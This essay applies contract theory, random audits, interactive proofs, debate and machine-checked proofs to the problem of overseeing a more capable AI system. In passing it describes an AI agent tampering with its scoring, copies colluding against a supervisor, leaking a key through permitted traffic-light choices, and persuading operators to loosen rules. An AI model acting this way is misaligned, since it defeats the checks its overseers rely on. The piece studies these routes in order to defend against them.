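The games can show how extra ability helps each side when the researchers have set the rules and decided what counts as winning, but they are much less informative about open-ended settings. Even in Wargames, where players can propose any action, a plan works only if the narrator, a language model, rules that it does. A player in Mafia can't read the other players' secret roles or tamper with the vote count. An AI system working inside a company's network might find ways to do the equivalent, and researchers can't use results from Mafia to predict how often it would succeed.

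## Can incentives be guaranteed when some of the agent's actions are unknown?

Economists have found a guarantee that holds even when some of the agent's actions are unknown, but it works through payment instead of inspection. It comes from contract theory, which studies how one party, the principal, should pay another, the agent, for work. The principal resembles the inspector and the agent resembles the inspectee, except that the principal sees only what the agent produces and pays according to that.

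Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal that knows some of the agent's possible actions and allows for any others. The principal assigns no probabilities to the unknown actions. It judges each contract by its lowest expected payoff to the principal across every set of actions the agent might have. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) suggests that this approach suits a principal hiring specialists who know more than it does.

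### Paying a share of output

Suppose the principal pays the agent a share α of output and keeps the rest. In Carroll's example, the share is one-third, and the principal knows of an action that would leave the agent with an expected 400 after costs. One such action would produce 1,800 at a cost of 200, since the agent would receive 600 and spend 200.

Extra actions can't make the agent worse off, because it can always ignore them. Whatever it chooses, it therefore expects at least 400 after costs. Its costs can't be negative, so its expected payment is also at least 400. The principal keeps 2 for every 1 it pays, so it expects at least 800. In general, if the agent can secure an expected payoff of V from the known actions, the principal's guarantee is

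V × (1 − α)/α.

With the known action, the principal gets 1,200. In the worst case, the agent has an unknown action that costs it nothing and produces slightly more than 1,200. The agent prefers this action because a third of its output is slightly more than the 400 the agent would net from the known action. The principal is then left with about 800.

An undetectable violation could do an inspector unlimited harm because the inspectee's gain was not tied to the inspector's loss. Here the share ties the two together, because the agent can earn more only by producing more.

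When the principal knows of one action, with output y and cost c, the best share to give the agent is √(c/y), which is one-third in this example. A share of 20 percent would guarantee the principal only 640, because the agent would have less to lose by switching to a worse action. A share of 50 percent would guarantee only 700, because the principal would give away too much.

### Why a cleverer contract doesn't help

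Suppose a contract pays half of the first 900 of output and a sixth of the rest. Like the flat one-third share, it pays 600 for an output of 1,800, so the known action still leaves the agent with 400. But if the agent also has a free action that produces just over 800, that action pays the agent slightly more than 400. The agent switches to it, and the principal keeps about 400, half of what the flat share guaranteed.

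Carroll's proof shows how to repair any such contract. On a graph of payment against output, the new contract is a straight line that passes through the point worst for the principal and never falls below the original curve. Here that point is a payment of 400 for an output of 800, and the line pays half of all output. The agent is at least as well off as before, because the line pays at least as much for every output. The known action now leaves the agent with 700, and the principal keeps as much as it pays, so the principal's guarantee rises from 400 to 700. Choosing a better share then raises it to 800.

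The line may include a fixed payment, which the principal can drop without changing what the agent does. Some linear contract, which pays the agent only a share, is therefore at least as good as any other single contract. The proof works even if the agent has only one unknown action, as long as that action could be anything. A principal that could rule out most possibilities might do better with a contract tailored to the rest.

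### Drawing the share at random

The principal can raise its guarantee further by drawing the share at random. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) find the best distribution to draw from in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. In the example, the principal should draw a share α between 0 and about 43 percent, with probability density proportional to 1/(1 − α), and tell the agent the share before it acts. This raises the guarantee from 800 to about 1,021.

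To see why, let e(α) be the expected output when the share is α. A small increase in the share raises the agent's payoff by that increase times e(α), so the area under e(α) from 0 to 43.3 percent equals the agent's payoff at the top share minus its payoff at a share of zero. The first is at least about 579, because the agent can always take the known action, and the second is at most zero. The area is therefore at least about 579. The principal keeps (1 − α)e(α), and the density cancels the factor of 1 − α, so the principal's expected payoff is the area divided by −ln(1 − 0.433), or at least 579/0.567.

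Randomizing the contract helps only if the agent's set of actions is fixed before the draw. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) notes that random contracts do no better than fixed ones against an adversary that adapts to the draw. If the agent could come up with a new action after learning its share, the lottery above would guarantee only about 540, and the principal would do better to offer a fixed one-third. An AI system that can search for new methods after learning how its work will be scored is closer to the adversary that adapts.

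### What the principal still has to know

The guarantee depends on how much the agent values the payment. If each unit of payment were worth only half a unit to the agent, the guarantee from a one-third share would fall from 800 to 400, and if it were worth a third of a unit, there would be no guarantee. Developers can't assume that an AI system values its training reward as the guarantee requires.

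Small errors by the agent matter less. If it settles for an action worth up to 20 less than its best one, the guarantee falls only from 800 to 760. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies agents like this when the principal knows every action but can use any form of contract. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, an agent that falls short of its best payoff by up to δ reduces what the principal can secure by at most 2√δ − δ. For δ = 0.01, that is 0.19, so a small mistake by the agent can mean a large loss for the principal in this model.

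The guarantee also depends on the agent not enjoying bad actions too much. If some unknown action is worth 100 to it regardless of payment, a one-third share guarantees only 600, because the agent will accept 100 less in pay to take that action. If the action is worth 1,600, the entire surplus from the known action, no contract guarantees anything. Carroll says the model is unsuitable when the agent might be able to steal all the output.

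Harm is a further problem, because the model sets the lowest possible output at zero and doesn't let the principal charge the agent for losses. Suppose a free action has a 67 percent chance of producing 1,800 and a 33 percent chance of causing 10,000 in damage. With a one-third share of output, the agent expects to earn 402 and takes the action, and the principal expects to lose 2,496.

Carroll's model can handle harmful unknown actions by measuring output from the worst possible outcome, so that the agent earns less the more damage it does. This is expensive, because the principal pays the agent for avoiding disaster as well as for producing output. In the example, the best guarantee is about 503 if the worst possible damage is 1,000, and zero if it is 3,200. If the possible damage is greater still, the principal is safer not hiring the agent. As with unlisted violations in an inspection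 game, this guarantee requires a known limit on the harm.

An agent with money could remove the problem by paying the principal 1,600 at the start, then keeping all the output and bearing any losses, but an AI system generally has nothing to pay with.

Finally, the principal needs reliable evidence about at least one action. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, study an agent that chooses which actions to reveal to a principal that thinks the list is complete. In one example, a software developer hides a faster way of working. If the principal can't check costs, the agent can claim that its best action costs as much as it produces. In the running example, it would claim a cost of 1,800 instead of 200, receive 1,800, and keep the whole surplus of 1,600. Carroll's principal allows for hidden actions, but it would also lose its guarantee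 if it believed a false cost for the only action it knew.

### When an action inflates the measurement

Carroll's proof assumes that the principal sees true output. Suppose a company pays an AI agent a third of an automatic score for its software, and the agent finds a free way to tamper with the scoring. The software is worthless but scores 3,000, so the agent receives 1,000, more than the 400 it could earn honestly. The company's records show a profit of 2,000, above the guaranteed 800, but it has lost the 1,000 it paid the agent.

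The guarantee still holds for measured output. Let m be the measured output and y the real output. The principal's real payoff is

y − αm = (1 − α)m − (m − y).

The first term on the right is at least 800, so if no action can inflate the measurement by more than 300, the principal is still guaranteed at least 500. If an action can inflate the measurement without limit, the principal's possible loss is also unlimited. The principal therefore doesn't need to know every way the agent could work, but it must know how much an unknown action could inflate the measurement.

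Measured output can diverge from real output even when agents don't tamper with anything. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces the problem to a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that agents shift their effort towards the tasks a principal can measure. For example, an AI system rewarded for passing tests may neglect whatever the tests don't cover.

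Greater ability can make this worse. In experiments from 2022 cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable agents often earned a higher measured reward than less capable ones while doing worse on the true objective. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), most of the many known cases of agents exploiting flawed rewards were harmless. That doesn't limit what an agent could gain from a flaw nobody has found.

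### A supervisor between principal and agent

Developers often put one AI system in charge of another. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, examine how this kind of hierarchy affects the guarantee. In their models the principal pays a supervisor according to output, and the supervisor decides how to pay the agent. The supervisor passes on incentives but doesn't inspect anything, so the models don't address catching violations.

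Adding a supervisor between the principal and the agent can lead to worse work even when the supervisor understands the agent perfectly. Suppose the principal pays half of output to whoever it contracts with, and knows of an action that produces 500 at a cost of 100 to the agent. The agent also has a free action, unknown to the principal, with a 40 percent chance of producing 500. An agent working directly for the principal would choose the first action, which leaves it with 150 instead of an expected 100. A supervisor would have to pay the agent about 167 for success to make the first action worthwhile, which would leave the supervisor with 83. The supervisor does better by paying the agent nothing and keeping the expected 100 from the free action.

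Applying Walton and Carroll's formulas to the earlier example, with an output of 1,800 at a cost of 200, shows how much of the guarantee is lost:

| Who works under the principal's contract | Best share to offer | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 33% | 800 |
| A supervisor that knows all the agent's actions | 42% | 384 |
| A supervisor that may know more than the principal, but not everything | 48% | 252 |

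Paying the supervisor a share of output is still the best contract in both of these cases, but another contract can be better when the supervisor knows exactly as much as the principal. In one of Walton and Carroll's examples, one known action produces 105 at a cost of 50 to the agent, and another produces 75 at a cost of 32. The best linear contract pays the supervisor two-thirds of output and guarantees the principal 5. Paying the supervisor 70 for an output of 105 and nothing for any other output guarantees the principal about 5.42.

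The second contract does better because a supervisor paid a simple share would aim for the cheaper action and give the agent weaker incentives. Paying nothing for an output of 75 removes that option. The improvement is small, and a linear contract still guarantees something. The larger concern for AI is that the supervisor and the agent might collude against the principal, especially if they are copies of the same model. Walton and Carroll leave collusion to a separate line of research.

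### Paying to inspect the agent's actions

A principal can also combine payment with inspection. In *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024), the principal asks for a particular action, pays for success, and can withhold the payment if an inspection shows that the agent did something else.

Their example has three actions, and success is worth 100 to the principal. A good action always succeeds and costs the agent 35, a mediocre one succeeds half the time and costs 10, and doing nothing costs nothing but succeeds 10 percent of the time. Checking whether the agent took the good action costs the principal 10. Without inspections, the principal has to pay 50 for success and keeps 50. If it always inspects, it can pay 35 and keep 55 after the cost of the inspection.

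Random inspections are better still. Ezra and colleagues propose paying 35 and inspecting with probability 3/7, which would give the principal about 60.7. But at those values the agent would prefer to do nothing, for an expected payoff of 2, because the good action leaves it with 0 after costs. Their calculation accounts for the mediocre action but not for doing nothing. Deterring both requires a payment of 37.5 and an inspection probability of 1/3, which gives the principal about 59.2.

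The slip is easy to correct because all three actions are on the list. An action missing from the list does more damage. Suppose the agent has an unlisted action that costs nothing and succeeds slightly more than 10 percent of the time. An inspection can still distinguish it from the good action, but the agent now prefers it, and the principal's payoff falls from 59.2 to about 4.2.

| Plan | Payoff if the list is complete | Lowest payoff with an unlisted action |
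|---|---|---|
| Pay 37.5 and inspect a third of the time | 59.2 | 4.2 |
| Pay 50, no inspections | 50 | 15 |
| Pay 59.2, no inspections (Carroll's best share) | 40.8 | 16.7 |

Inspections let the principal pay the agent less, but the agent then has less to lose by switching to an unlisted action. The first row also assumes that the unlisted action can't be mistaken for the good one. If it can, the lowest payoff is about 0.8.

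Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, apply a related idea to companies that buy work from AI providers. A provider might secretly use a cheaper model than the customer expects, so the customer runs a cheap, rough evaluation and can then pay for a better one. The customer inspects the result, whereas the inspector in Ezra and colleagues' model inspects the action. The customer still needs a complete list of the models the provider might use, what each costs and how it tends to score.

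Inspection can also cost so much that the principal gains nothing. In one of Saig and colleagues' examples, good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, but distinguishing it from worthless work requires an evaluation that costs another 1, so the customer gets zero whatever it does.

In theory, the customer could spend almost nothing on inspections by promising an enormous payment for good work and inspecting very rarely. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and rule it out, either by capping the payment after an inspection or by assuming that the customer can't commit to an inspection rate.

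Inspecting results can protect a principal from unknown actions if the inspection reveals true output. For example, the earlier company that pays a third of a score might know that true output can't exceed 1,800 and reject any higher score. It might also audit a random half of the agent's reports and pay nothing for any it finds to be inflated. The honest known action would still leave the agent with 400.

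The worst unlisted action is now a free one that produces 1,800 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, with the agent reporting 1,800 either way. The agent expects 200 from its honest reports and 200 from the inflated ones that escape an audit, so this action is as good for it as the known one. The company gets an average output of 600 and pays 400, so it is guaranteed 200 before the cost of the audits. Auditing every report would restore the guarantee to 800, while auditing three in seven or fewer would guarantee nothing.

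The company needs audits that the agent can't fool, and it has to finish them before it pays, but it doesn't need to know how the agent might tamper with the score. To audit software, the company might have people test it independently. For research whose value takes years to emerge, the company may have no true output to audit when the payment is due.

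## Which checks hold against an inspectee of any ability?

Some checks have an error bound that doesn't depend on what the inspectee wants or how well it reasons. The simplest is a random sample of finished work. Suppose an AI system has processed N = 1,000 invoices, and any fraud worth committing would have to alter at least r = 10 of them. The inspector picks m invoices at random and examines each one. If it recognizes every altered invoice it sees, its chance of finding at least one is

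1 − (N − r choose m)/(N choose m),

where "N choose m" is the number of ways of picking m items out of N. Examining 100 invoices catches the fraud about 65 percent of the time, and examining 300 catches it about 97 percent of the time.

The inspectee gains nothing by choosing the invoices cleverly, because a random sample is equally likely to miss any ten. Altering more than ten only makes detection more likely. The chance of detection depends far more on the share of invoices the fraud has to alter than on the total number of invoices. If the fraud has to alter 1 percent of a million invoices, a sample of 300 catches it 95 percent of the time. If altering one invoice in 1,000 is enough, the same sample catches it only 26 percent of the time. A sample of the files in a large program will usually miss a single back door for the same reason.

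The bound requires a complete list of invoices that the inspectee can't change after the draw, and a draw that it can't predict. The inspector also has to recognize altered invoices. If it has an independent 50 percent chance of recognizing each one, a sample of 300 exposes the fraud about 80 percent of the time, but if one trick hides every alteration, the sample exposes nothing.

The work must also exist before the inspector draws the sample, so that being picked can't change it. An altered invoice, for example, stays altered when an inspector picks it up. Running 1,000 tests on an AI system doesn't meet this condition, because the system hasn't yet done the work the company cares about and may act differently in a test.

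### Dice and ballots

Election officials use random samples against opponents whose aims and methods they may know nothing about. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly chosen paper ballots to check the result the counting machines reported. They keep adding ballots until the evidence for that result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. If the reported result is wrong, the chance that the audit accepts it is at most the risk limit, which officials set in advance. *MERGE* (2024) requires this to hold however the wrong result came about. An adversary may choose any margin and spread the false records in any way, as long as it commits to the records before the auditors draw the sample.

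The auditors can work out from the reported margin how large a fraud would have to be to change the winner. Suppose the machines report a lead of 1,000 votes among 100,000 ballots. Switching one ballot from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two, so at least 500 records must be wrong if the reported winner didn't win. If the auditors compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it, and accept the result only if they find no errors, they need about 600 ballots for a risk limit of 5 percent. With a lead of 10,000 votes, they would need about 60.

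Officials draw the sample in public. According to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), Colorado rolls ten-sided dice 20 times in a public ceremony and uses the digits to seed a pseudorandom generator, so anyone can work out which ballots the auditors should pull. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) refers to videos of a similar ceremony in San Francisco in June 2016.

Publishing the seed is safe only if the ballots are already in a fixed order. An adversary that knew the seed before the ballots were stacked could arrange them so that the auditors pulled only ballots supporting the false result. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* therefore suggests that polling places might generate their own seeds after stacking the ballots. Officials also have to guard the ballots between the dice roll and the examination, since anyone who knows the seed can work out which ones to swap.

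Auditors pick from a manifest, which lists the ballots and where to find them, so a ballot missing from the manifest can't enter the sample. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) allows for an inaccurate manifest by setting aside part of the risk limit and part of the margin. If the auditors in the example reserve one percentage point of risk for duplicates, another for other errors in the manifest, and a fifth of the margin for both, they need about 870 ballots instead of 600.

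The same procedure can protect AI evaluations from cherry-picked data. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), the data's owner first makes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties the owner to one version of the data without revealing it. A public source of randomness then determines the sample. Nobody should be able to redraw the sample secretly, because repeated draws make fraud much easier to hide. A single sample of 300 invoices misses the fraud in the earlier example only 2.8 percent of the time, but someone who could draw 25 samples and keep the most convenient one would have an even chance of hiding it.

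### Checking a calculation without redoing it

Sampling is a weak check when a single wrong entry can cause the harm. For some calculations, the inspector can do better by checking a random combination of all the entries.

Suppose the inspectee multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and reports the product C. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check C without recomputing the product. The inspector picks a column x of n random zeros and ones, then compares A(Bx) with Cx. If C is correct, the two always match.

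For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the inspectee reports a matrix C with 13 in place of 12. If x = (0, 1), the inspector gets (6, 12) from A(Bx) and (6, 13) from Cx, which exposes the error. If x = (1, 0), the inspector gets (4, 10) from both and misses the error. Two of the four possible columns of 0s and 1s expose it.

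Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j. Whatever the other random digits are, changing the j-th digit from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in that entry's row by the size of the error, so the mismatch can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong answer, even one designed to escape detection, therefore passes each round with probability at most 1/2, and passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

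The check also takes much less computation than the work. With n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take about six billion. Better methods narrow the gap but can't close it. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found a method that takes roughly n^2.25 steps, then proved that no arithmetic circuit (a fixed sequence of operations such as addition and multiplication) can improve on that exponent. A round of Freivalds' test takes only about n² steps.

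The inspector has to choose x after receiving C, because an inspectee that knew x would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C. The inspector must also do its arithmetic correctly on the right A and B.

Neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a customer could use this kind of test to check that a provider ran the calculation. But computers usually round these products, so the customer would have to tolerate small mismatches, and a provider could hide small errors among them. Even a result with no mismatches wouldn't show that the network's answers were good.

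### Questioning a stronger prover

An interactive proof carries out this kind of check through questions and answers. A prover makes a claim, and a verifier with much less computing power asks it questions that depend on random numbers. The procedure is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. It is sound if no prover, even one with unlimited computing power, has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

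The sum-check protocol shows how this is possible. The prover claims to know the total of a formula over all 2^100 ways of setting its 100 variables to 0 or 1, far too many for the verifier to add up. Suppose no variable in the formula is raised to a power above 3. Both sides do their arithmetic modulo a prime near 10^18, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it.

1. The prover sends a polynomial s(y). This is supposed to be the total over the other 99 variables when the first variable equals y.
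2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total. If the total is false, the true polynomial would fail this check, so the prover has to send a false one.
3. The verifier picks a random number t, and the prover now has to justify its value for s(t). Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so the false one is right at t with a probability of about 3 in 10^18.
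4. They do the same for each remaining variable. The verifier then knows a number for every variable and works out the formula itself at that single point.

The probability that a false claim passes all 100 rounds is at most about 300 in 10^18. Even a prover that can compute all 2^100 terms can't know which t the verifier will pick.

Interactive proofs exist for a very wide range of problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) restates the classic result that IP = PSPACE, which means that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is determining which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

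In the general case, though, an honest prover may need astronomical computing power to answer the questions, so an AI system could be right and have no practical way to prove it. The claim must also be a precise mathematical statement, which rules out claims such as "this business plan is sound".

### What carries over to debate

AI debate is meant to do something similar for questions that depend on human judgement. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a human judge decides which one wins. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of one system proposing a large change to a program and another attacking it. The attacker questions one function, then one step in that function, then a library the step relies on. Eventually the judge only has to look up which version of the library is in use.

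The original theory, from 2018, assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, which a dishonest one can exploit. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a standard test to learn that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which to attack.

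In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, one debater, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims, but the other, the estimator, only assigns each claim a probability. The prover then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. If just one of the ten ranges contains a factor, the estimator can give each claim a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the likely error shrinks to 0.01. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so its reward is small. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly.

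The guarantee depends on how fragile the prover's argument is, measured by a number ρ. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favorable studies, or one sixth of all studies, would have to flip before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, ρ = 10.

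If the argument splits into smaller claims d times, an honest prover can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), provided that it can answer every smaller claim and its argument stays within ρ. For any prover that answers a share p of questions correctly, some estimator can hold its average score to at most

p/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more work. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest score is at least 1/256. To make sure that a prover with p = 0.9 scores less than this, the estimator needs η below about 0.0004. Its workload grows with 1/η², which is more than six million here, and also by a factor of more than eight for each extra claim in a round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the two sides' effort as comparable, and in the theory it is, but these factors could still make training very expensive.

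Debate therefore keeps the randomness and the small final check of an interactive proof, but it is not sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. The estimator must be able to use the prover's own abilities and do somewhat more computing than the prover. The theorem does not cover a prover stronger than every available estimator. It also does not cover two debaters that collude, because it assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss.

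It also assumes the random draws are trustworthy and the person's final judgement is correct. If the best available argument is too fragile, the prover loses even when it is right, which is safe but unhelpful. The limit on a dishonest prover's score applies to its average over questions, so lying on one question in 10,000 hardly lowers its score. Sampling has the same weakness, which matters most when one wrong answer could be catastrophic.

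A debater that answers every question correctly could still do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest arguments can disclose information that should be withheld.

An earlier version of the debate theorem contained an error in the definition of a fragile argument. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected it. Mathematicians can guard against such mistakes by writing proofs in a language that a computer can check.

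### Proofs from a stronger author

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. Checking a proof this way doesn't require the ability to find it, so the kernel can check the work of an author far more capable than itself or its users.

In November 2026 AI systems used Lean for a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The determinant and the permanent of a matrix are both sums of products, each with one number from every row and column. The determinant subtracts some of the products, while the permanent adds them all. The determinant is easy to compute, but Leslie Valiant conjectured that no arithmetic circuit of reasonable size can compute the permanent for large matrices, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic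 released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI another later that day. Both came with versions for Lean. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks the result as the year's most important in its field so far.

Machine checking matters even more when a proof is too long for anyone to read in full. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the AI-written proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. At one line a second, reading it would take about 600 eight-hour days.

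A person still has to read the statement of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, a^n + b^n never equals c^n. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

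Some statements are very hard to check by eye. A Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. An AI system wrote the library that contains them, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. An inspectee that writes the definitions can make the statement easier to prove.

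In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) considers mistakes of this kind a bigger problem than bugs in Lean. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a related objection, that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't match the written proof. This objection is serious for anyone relying on the written proof, but an inspector who only needs the theorem can ignore it as long as the Lean statement is right, because any valid proof will do.

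The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and both the Lean kernel and a second checker accepted it. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in an outdated version of the second checker. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within days.

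Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that extra checkers help much and knows of no case where one caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. But two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher using a specialized AI had helped find several more mistakes in the kernel, and that the second checker caught all of them.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker for Lean called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is consistent, so it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used it to check the Riemann hypothesis proof when that proof appeared. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the checker and its consistency proof, under Breitner's supervision. Users have to trust the older kernel, which checked the consistency proof, and the people who decided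 what "consistent" should mean, but they don't have to trust Claude's intentions.

### Closing the action set

These checks cover only what the inspectee submits. To control its other actions, a developer can restrict the system so that it can take only actions on the inspector's list.

Suppose an AI system manages a city's traffic lights by choosing one of eight plans every minute. Engineers have made sure that each plan, and each switch between plans, is safe. Separate software ignores any other message from the system. A malicious system can cause delays all day, but it can't use the lights to cause a crash. The city can calculate the worst delay in advance without knowing the system's payoffs or abilities.

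The engineers still have to think about everything a permitted action can do. Choosing one of eight plans can convey three bits of information. If the system had access to a 256-bit encryption key, it could use 86 choices to reveal the key to someone watching the lights. Every choice would be on the list, but the engineers might have considered only its effect on traffic.

A more basic objection is that the list is never complete. The software that enforces it has bugs. Hardware gives off heat and radio signals, and its timing can reveal what it is doing. A system can also persuade its operators to loosen the rules. A more capable inspectee will find more of these routes. In Lean, a proof checker only has to accept or reject what an author submits, yet a false proof got past two checkers. A proof file can also contain code that acts on the computer checking it. Xena describes examining a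 13-million-line proof from Anthropic inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files.

One reply is that developers can prove the barrier itself works. The consistency proof of con-leche rules out programming mistakes in that checker, though bugs could remain in the compiler and the other software that runs it. Lean's developers therefore also offer a version in a different programming language, with its own compiler. If each version had a 10 percent chance of an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be 1 percent. The false Collatz proof is a reason to be cautious about that figure, because it worked only by exploiting two separate flaws.

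Another reply is to put the barrier where it holds whatever else the inspectee does. After the Collatz incident, some people suggested removing the advanced programming features that the false proof had used. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could write the compiled files directly or tamper with the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject a bad proof however someone made it, and it has to run in its own process. The developers then have to get the kernel right and stop anyone interfering with it, but they don't have to list every way of making a bad proof.

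Developers can also limit the harm from whatever they have missed by running the system without a network connection, erasing its memory after each task, and requiring two people to approve any change to the rules. These measures need the same scrutiny as the first barrier.

The objection is still logically correct, since nobody can list everything a physical machine might do. But the inspector now has to understand its own software, hardware and procedures instead of guessing what the system wants. This is an advantage because it can examine and repair them before the system is switched on, even if a very capable system might eventually understand the equipment better than its designers do.

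### How much work fits these checks?

Mathematics is probably the field best suited to these checks, but even there they don't cover everything. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code and estimates that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In the remaining 250 or so papers, 35 percent of the total, the code at least states the main result. Some of the other formal versions may have been unfinished, because Xena's author suspects that OpenAI published before all of them were ready.

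This also works in part for software. A developer can ask an AI system for a program along with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification. But someone has to write the specification, and it is easy to leave something out. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this, but nobody has a comparably short description of what a hospital's records system should do.

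Other answers are easy to check without a formal proof. If an AI system plans delivery routes, a short program can confirm that the plan delivers every parcel and keeps every driver within the legal hours, but confirming that it is the cheapest plan is harder. Random sampling suits large batches of similar records, as long as a few bad ones can't do serious harm.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of AI systems' work falls into these categories. Much of what people want from advanced systems clearly doesn't, including advice, negotiation and long research projects, though parts of such work do. In a drug-discovery project, an inspector could verify the statistical calculations, sample the laboratory records and limit which machines the system can operate. The inspector would still have to judge whether the system chose the most promising drug or quietly passed over a better one.
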